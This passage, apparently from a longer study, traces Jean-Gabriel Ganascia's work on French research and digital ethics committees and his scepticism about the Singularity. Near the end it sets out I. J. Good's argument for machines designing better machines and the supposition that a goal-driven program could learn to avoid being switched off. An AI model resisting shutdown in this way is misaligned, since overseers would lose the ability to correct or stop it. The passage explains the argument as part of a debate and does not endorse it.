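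The committee also wanted scientists and lawyers to study the precautionary principle together. French courts had reached opposite conclusions about whether the hepatitis B vaccine could cause multiple sclerosis. The country's highest civil court could uphold both conclusions because it checks the lower courts' reasoning but leaves the facts to them.

Only one recommendation mentions digital technology. It suggests new ethics committees for fields such as digital technology and climate, either modelled on the CCNE or within an enlarged CCNE that would include CNPEN, the pilot committee for digital ethics. Inside the CNRS, the committee wanted the institutes' scientific councils to consider the risks of research in their fields and, if necessary, seek an opinion from COMETS. It wanted individual researchers to do the same for their own work, with help from the CNRS ethics officer. This relies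 on people with a stake in the research to raise the first concerns, and a team that hopes to publish on inferring character from faces is unlikely to report itself.

### Ganascia on contact tracing

Ganascia took a position on surveillance under his own name in a May 2020 essay, ten months before the committee approved opinion no. 41. According to a note at the end, the essay grew out of discussions with COMETS members but does not state their position or that of the CNRS.

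Ganascia observed that scientists often oppose government surveillance on principle, and he considered this legitimate in ordinary times. In a major crisis, he wanted them to move from an ethics of conviction to an ethics of responsibility, a distinction that goes back to the sociologist Max Weber. The first means standing by a principle whatever happens, and the second means answering for the foreseeable results of one's stand. He concluded that if electronic tracking could shorten the lockdown and prevent a new wave, it would be wrong to oppose it in the name of privacy in general.

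His conditions were that the surveillance be limited in time and that the authorities collect data only for clearly stated needs and in proportion to them. They had to delete personal data after the crisis. Any rules that restricted freedom had to be reversible, so that normal law could return.

The conditions are sensible, but the argument depends on the app being effective. The French government released the StopCovid app in 2020 and replaced it with TousAntiCovid on 22 October. Both were meant to break chains of infection. In March 2021 COMETS noted that the effectiveness of TousAntiCovid still had to be assessed. Without evidence that an app worked, an ethics of responsibility gave no clear reason to accept it, because there was no known benefit to weigh against the intrusion.

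Some French citizens refused the apps because they thought they limited their freedom of movement. The committee acknowledged these fears, and similar ones elsewhere in Europe, but thought them exaggerated. It replied that the French apps were transparent, that the data protection authority had audited them, and that they were very different from mass surveillance in China. The first two points answer part of the objection, but the comparison with China is weak because an app can be far better than Chinese surveillance and still be unnecessary.

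Ganascia and the committee both gave great weight to whether a measure can be undone, but they understood "responsibility" differently. The committee followed Jonas, for whom it meant holding back for the sake of future generations. In May 2020, Ganascia took it to mean being ready to accept surveillance for the sake of people who were already falling ill.

### Viruses, the climate and the limits of the distinction

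In April 2023 COMETS, by then chaired by Christine Noiville, was working on neurocognitive technologies and robots. Its members included Catherine Pelachaud, a research director at an institute for intelligent systems and robotics. COMETS returned most directly to the subject of dangerous research in opinion no. 47, *Manipuler les virus, manipuler le climat*, which it approved on 10 June 2025. Ganascia was not in the working group, but Philippe Askenazy and Patrice Debré worked on both this opinion and no. 41.

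The committee chose two controversial fields, gain-of-function experiments and solar radiation modification. In gain-of-function experiments, researchers make a virus or bacterium more infectious or virulent to learn how it might spread and how to fight it. In solar radiation modification, engineers would inject sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere to reflect sunlight and cool the planet. The injections could disrupt rainfall in distant countries, and temperatures could rebound if they stopped.

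Research on modified viruses and on solar geoengineering both challenge the idea that only the applications of science, and not basic research, should cause concern. A modified virus can escape from a laboratory before anybody has applied the research. Solar geoengineering is a harder case, because a computer simulation releases nothing into the air. COMETS nevertheless thought that purely theoretical work could carry social and political risks. It might give governments an excuse to cut emissions more slowly, or create a community of researchers and funders with an interest in deploying the technique. The committee stated in a note that knowledge is not neutral, and Noiville repeated the point in an interview for the CNRS website, *These topics raise the same question, namely the responsibility of scientists*.

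The committee still favoured funding research on solar geoengineering. It argued that without public research, the evidence would come from companies and states that wanted to promote the technique. But it wanted the work to remain theoretical, with no prototypes, and to concentrate on assessing the effects and detecting what others were doing. Noiville explained that, for now, this also excluded tests in real settings. The committee therefore still uses the distinction between research and application to guide what the CNRS should allow, but no longer to exempt basic research from examination.

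The 2025 opinion also qualifies the defence of free choice in opinion no. 35. COMETS observed that researchers usually choose subjects based on their intellectual interests and the available money, sometimes without considering together where the work may lead. For high-risk fields, it wanted a collective assessment of risks and benefits, with regular reviews and "exit doors" that would let an institution abandon a project it had already funded. The Institut Pasteur had set up such a system for risky biology in 2021, with a review every six months, and the CNRS was preparing its own. COMETS asked that the assessment panels include people trained in ethics, law and social science, so that biologists would not be the only judges of each other's work.

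This is much firmer than the 2021 advice, which relied on researchers and their institutes to raise concerns. The committee intended it for all research with high collective risks, and a note cited the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", the idea that some technology may one day devastate civilisation almost by default. But the committee mentioned AI only in passing, alongside human cloning, as a question of human freedom and dignity. If the CNRS applied the same reasoning to AI, a team working on a generic method could no longer avoid review by pointing out that other people develop the harmful applications.

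## Ganascia's part in national AI ethics bodies and in public debate

France had no national ethics committee for computing research when Ganascia first worked on the subject. He wrote the 2009 report on information technology with a group that Joseph Mariani coordinated. As the group was finishing, its members discovered that Michel Cosnard, the head of the computing institute Inria, had asked Claude Kirchner, Gilles Dowek and others for a report on the same questions. The two groups met and presented their work together at the Maison de la chimie in Paris on 11 January 2010. Ganascia told Froidevaux in 2016 that they had concluded, among other things, that the digital sciences needed an ethics committee. The idea was not his alone, since Inria's group had already put the creation of such a committee in the title of its report.

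### CERNA and the robots

Allistene, the alliance of French digital research bodies, then set up a commission, CERNA, and Ganascia became a member. He helped write CERNA's first report, *Éthique de la recherche en robotique* (2014), as one of six people in a working group led by the roboticist Raja Chatila.

The group asked designers to plan for when a person needs to take back control of a robot, and to record the robot's behaviour so that someone can explain it afterwards. It said that if a robot imitates a living being, researchers should ask what the resemblance is for and study its effects, especially on children and frail people. A prosthesis that repairs a lost ability may also give its user a new one, so the group wanted researchers to consider whether the user can reverse the change. It also recommended that research institutions create operational ethics committees for digital science,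 as the life sciences had done.

CERNA considered only developments that roboticists found plausible, to avoid adding to the confusion with science fiction. It also defined a robot as a physical machine, which left out software agents. That definition is now too narrow. As of late 2026, software agents often complete programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and the question of how a person takes back control applies equally to them.

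### The national committee and its successor

CNPEN, the pilot committee for digital ethics, began work in December 2019 at the prime minister's initiative and under the CCNE. Kirchner directed it. It had about thirty members, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin, and planned its first plenary for 4 December. CNPEN (2022) describes a procedure much like that of COMETS, in which working groups draft opinions and a monthly plenary debates them.

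Ganascia appears on CNPEN's undated list of members as the former chair of the CNRS ethics committee, so he was a member after his COMETS term ended. The list does not give the date he joined.

Ganascia was co-rapporteur, with Karine Dognin-Sauze, of CNPEN's opinion no. 8, on technologies that recognise people's faces, postures and behaviour. CNPEN (2024) announced the opinion on 29 January 2024, with 19 recommendations. It recommended that operators openly state every purpose of a system and warn of possible bias when they install it. It also recommended that anyone testing such a system first write down the test's aims, hypotheses, participants and duration. Ganascia said in the announcement that the opinion sought neither to condemn these technologies nor to glorify them.

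CNPEN's opinion is milder in tone than COMETS's opinion no. 41, which had compared software that infers character from faces to nineteenth-century criminology. CNPEN also took a different approach and wanted a rigorous assessment of each use in its own context. That suits a technology that can unlock a phone or follow a crowd. But a city could approve fifty camera systems one by one, each for a good reason, and end up with a network that nobody would have approved as a whole. CNPEN (2024) recognized this problem, writing that the accumulation of applications called for collective reflection on whether they were justified.

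A permanent committee, the CCNEN, which the government created by decree in May 2024, has replaced the pilot one. CCNE (2025) welcomed Kirchner's appointment as president of the CCNEN. The other twenty members, named in CCNEN's *Le Comité consultatif national d'éthique du numérique annonce la nomination* (2025), do not include Ganascia, but they do include Chatila, Alexei Grinbaum and Catherine Tessier, who had all worked with him on the robotics report. Five of that report's six authors, including Ganascia, had also sat on CNPEN. French digital ethics has depended on a small circle of people who have known each other for years, so when one of these bodies agrees with Ganascia, it may only be because its members already shared his outlook.

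### An ethics committee for the employment service

On 15 February 2021, while Ganascia still chaired COMETS, the public employment service Pôle emploi (now France Travail) launched an outside committee on the ethics of its AI. Pôle emploi (2021) listed eleven members, with Ganascia and Kirchner as the ethics experts. The others included a computer scientist, a lawyer, trade union and employers' representatives, and an officer of a national movement of unemployed people. Ganascia later became chair, according to CNPEN's list, and still gave this as one of his titles in *Limites éthiques du partage des données de la recherche*, his slides for a November 2024 talk (Ganascia, 2024).

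Pôle emploi adopted a charter for ethical AI in 2022. Its seven commitments cover the purpose and legitimacy of algorithms, human-centred use, fairness, freedom of choice, transparency, security and environmental impact. The committee assesses each of the service's AI projects against them, according to JILPT (2025), the Japanese labour research institute. For example, a program that learned from past hiring to match people to vacancies might pass over applicants from poor districts because employers used to, and the committee could object on grounds of fairness.

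This body is much closer to an operational committee than COMETS was, since its members examine actual projects. But they can only give opinions and recommendations, and the management of the service they advise decides what to do with them.

### Real and false fears

The "false fears" of computer scientists such as Hans Moravec and Hugo de Garis irritated Ganascia. Moravec expected intelligent robots to succeed humanity, and de Garis foresaw a war over whether to build machines of godlike intelligence. When Ganascia gave Froidevaux his own examples of danger in 2016, he chose statistical models already in use.

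One was the LSI-R, a questionnaire used in the United States to estimate how likely an offender is to commit another crime. Courts give longer sentences to people with high scores. The questionnaire disadvantages people from poor neighbourhoods, because the police are more likely to have arrested them before, even if they did nothing wrong. A harsher sentence then makes it harder to find work, which makes a new offence more likely. The score helps bring about what it predicts, so a court that checked it against later convictions would find it accurate.

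His other example was stock market prediction models. Developers train them on ordinary trading days, so the models have no relevant training data for a crash, when mistakes cost the most.

Ganascia explained the logic behind both cases at a hearing with deputies who were preparing a revision of the bioethics law. In the Assemblée nationale's record, *Audition de M. Jean-Gabriel Ganascia* (2018), he said that machine learning infers a general rule from examples. This is legitimate only if the examples resemble the situations where people will apply the rule. Even then, the program finds correlations, which may not be causes. For example, people who use sunscreen get more skin cancer, because they spend more time in the sun.

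He told the deputies about a program that had diagnosed melanoma from phone photographs more reliably than 21 dermatologists. He did not dispute the result, but he worried that insurers might hold doctors liable for departing from a machine's recommendation, which would in effect hand the decision to the machine. He wanted people to resist this, and wanted medical software to give reasons that a doctor could follow and reject. He also said that no method makes data completely anonymous, because someone can still identify a patient by cross-checking records after the name is removed.

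He also thought that the word "algorithm" frightened people for no good reason, and argued that a constitution is an algorithm too, since it lays down what to do in each situation. The comparison is too generous, because judges argue for years about what a constitution requires, and citizens can read it, while the people affected by a risk score often cannot find out how it works. Ganascia conceded the second point when he went on to say that the trouble lies in machines that process masses of data opaquely.

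### The myth of the Singularity

In *Le mythe de la Singularité*, Ganascia (2017) argued that the Singularity is a myth that looks scientific. Its advocates rely on Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, but a past trend is not guaranteed to continue, and chips face physical limits. More computing power also would not give a machine a will of its own, since a program that learns still pursues aims that people have set. Ganascia compared belief in the Singularity to ancient Gnosticism, which promised to free the mind from a defective world. He also argued that technology companies warned the public about the machines they were building because talk of a distant catastrophe makes them look responsible and draws attention away from their growing political power.

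The mathematician Irving John Good set out the best reply in 1965, and it does not depend on Moore's law. Designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine that far surpassed people at every intellectual task could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Human intelligence would soon fall behind. Such a machine could also escape control without having a will of its own. A program given a goal may learn to avoid being switched off, because it cannot reach the goal once it is off. The parliamentary report *Pour une intelligence artificielle maîtrisée, utile et démystifiée* (de Ganay and Gillot, 2017) noted that Google was already studying this problem in 2016.

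Ganascia's own research supports part of this reply. From 2016 he worked with Olivier Kempf and the cyberdefence specialist Thierry Berthier on a scenario in which AI systems drift into a military crisis. They assumed that the systems had no wish to harm anyone and no understanding of what they were doing, and gave them only abilities that already existed or were under development. The danger came from a chain of human choices and automatic responses, each harmless on its own. Ganascia therefore took loss of control seriously. He had also described how stock market models fail outside their training data, which is one way control can be lost.

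### How far his views travelled

The clearest evidence that legislators listened to Ganascia is the 2017 report by OPECST, the parliamentary office that assesses science and technology. OPECST held a day of public hearings at the Senate on 19 January 2017, and Ganascia was the first expert to speak. More than 97,000 people watched live on Facebook, then a record for the Senate.

According to the transcript published by the Assemblée nationale, Ganascia spent most of his time on the history of AI and ended with politics. He argued that private companies were moving into the core functions of the state. As examples, he said that large firms wanted permission to counter-attack in cyberspace and that Facebook and Google could recognise faces better than the government, which had neither the images nor the legal right to use them.

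De Ganay and Gillot cited Ganascia on several points. They noted that he, like Chatila and CERNA's president Max Dauchet, thought superintelligence was still far off. They also quoted him mocking the commonplace that AI never delivers anything, so they did not treat him as a sceptic about the whole field. Their conclusions fit his views. They dismissed the best-known public warning about AI, an open letter of January 2015, as lacking any serious argument. They also refused to use the precautionary principle to restrict AI research in advance, and called for vigilance about alarmist uses of the idea of AI.

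It is hard to credit Ganascia with any of this, because the rapporteurs quoted many others to the same effect, including Yann LeCun, who directed AI research at Facebook. They also heard a different view from Gérard Sabah, a retired CNRS research director who spoke straight after Ganascia. Sabah said that nobody had ever proved strong AI, meaning AI that matches human intelligence in general, to be either possible or impossible. He also asked how people would keep control of machines that learn and modify themselves. The rapporteurs sided with Sabah on strong AI, writing that it made no sense to deny the possibility, though they considered an imminent threat pure fantasy.

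The only documented link between Ganascia and France's national AI strategy is weak, and runs through the 2017 report for which he was a witness. The mathematician and deputy Cédric Villani delivered the report that led to the strategy in March 2018. It lists the members of his team at the front, and Ganascia is not among them. In a later hearing, OPECST's *Audition de M. Bertrand Pailhès, coordonnateur national de la stratégie d'intelligence artificielle*, Villani praised the quality of the 2017 report and noted that it had preceded his own mission. His praise does not show that he took anything from that report, let alone from Ganascia's testimony.

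One recommendation from within the CNRS borrows directly from Ganascia. *Recommandations résultant du séminaire « Éthique »*, by the scientific council of the CNRS's computing institute, dates from February 2021 and opens with an example taken from him, the contrast between Elon Musk's plans for brain implants and their medical use. COMETS drew the same contrast a month later. The council used the example to show how hard such questions are, but its requests for ethics training and a contact point for researchers with practical problems came out of a seminar where the speakers were Kirchner and three others.

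In May 2023, after Ganascia had left the COMETS chair, France's economic and social council (CESE) published a hearing with him on AI, *Jean-Gabriel Ganascia (Comité d'éthique du CNRS)* (2023), which presented him as the committee's current chair. Officials evidently still saw him as speaking for the CNRS on ethics, so his personal views are easy to mistake for the committee's.

### His judgements and the AI of 2026

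Ganascia kept to his position after chatbots made AI a daily tool. In an interview with Visionary Marketing (2024), he insisted that people must keep control of the machine and should be wary of the people behind AI rather than of AI itself. He distinguished the Singularity from the superintelligence described by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and linked both to transhumanism. In his slides of November 2024, he argued that scientists lose nothing by sharing data, but warned that the big technology companies or other countries might take advantage of it.

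Some of his older forecasts have held up well. In January 2017 he told parliament that whoever controlled the conversational assistant through which people ordered a pizza would have a decisive hold over the whole fast-food trade. Companies now compete fiercely to sell personal agents that shop for their users.

His view that superintelligence was far off has held up less well. By late 2026 AI systems have proved famous theorems that mathematicians had been unable to prove for decades, and they do a growing share of the research at the companies that build them. The second development matters more for his argument, because Good described machines that help to design better machines in 1965. People still direct this work, and the runaway process that Good predicted has not happened. But Ganascia's distinction between the machine and the people behind it is harder to apply when those people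 have only imperfect methods for aligning and monitoring what they build.

Warnings that Ganascia called false fears have now reached public employment services, a field in which he has chaired an ethics committee. On 26 February 2026, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, spoke on France Inter radio about the uncontrolled power of AI systems. Two months later, WAPES (2026), the world association of public employment services, published a white paper on AI whose author traced its central question to that interview.
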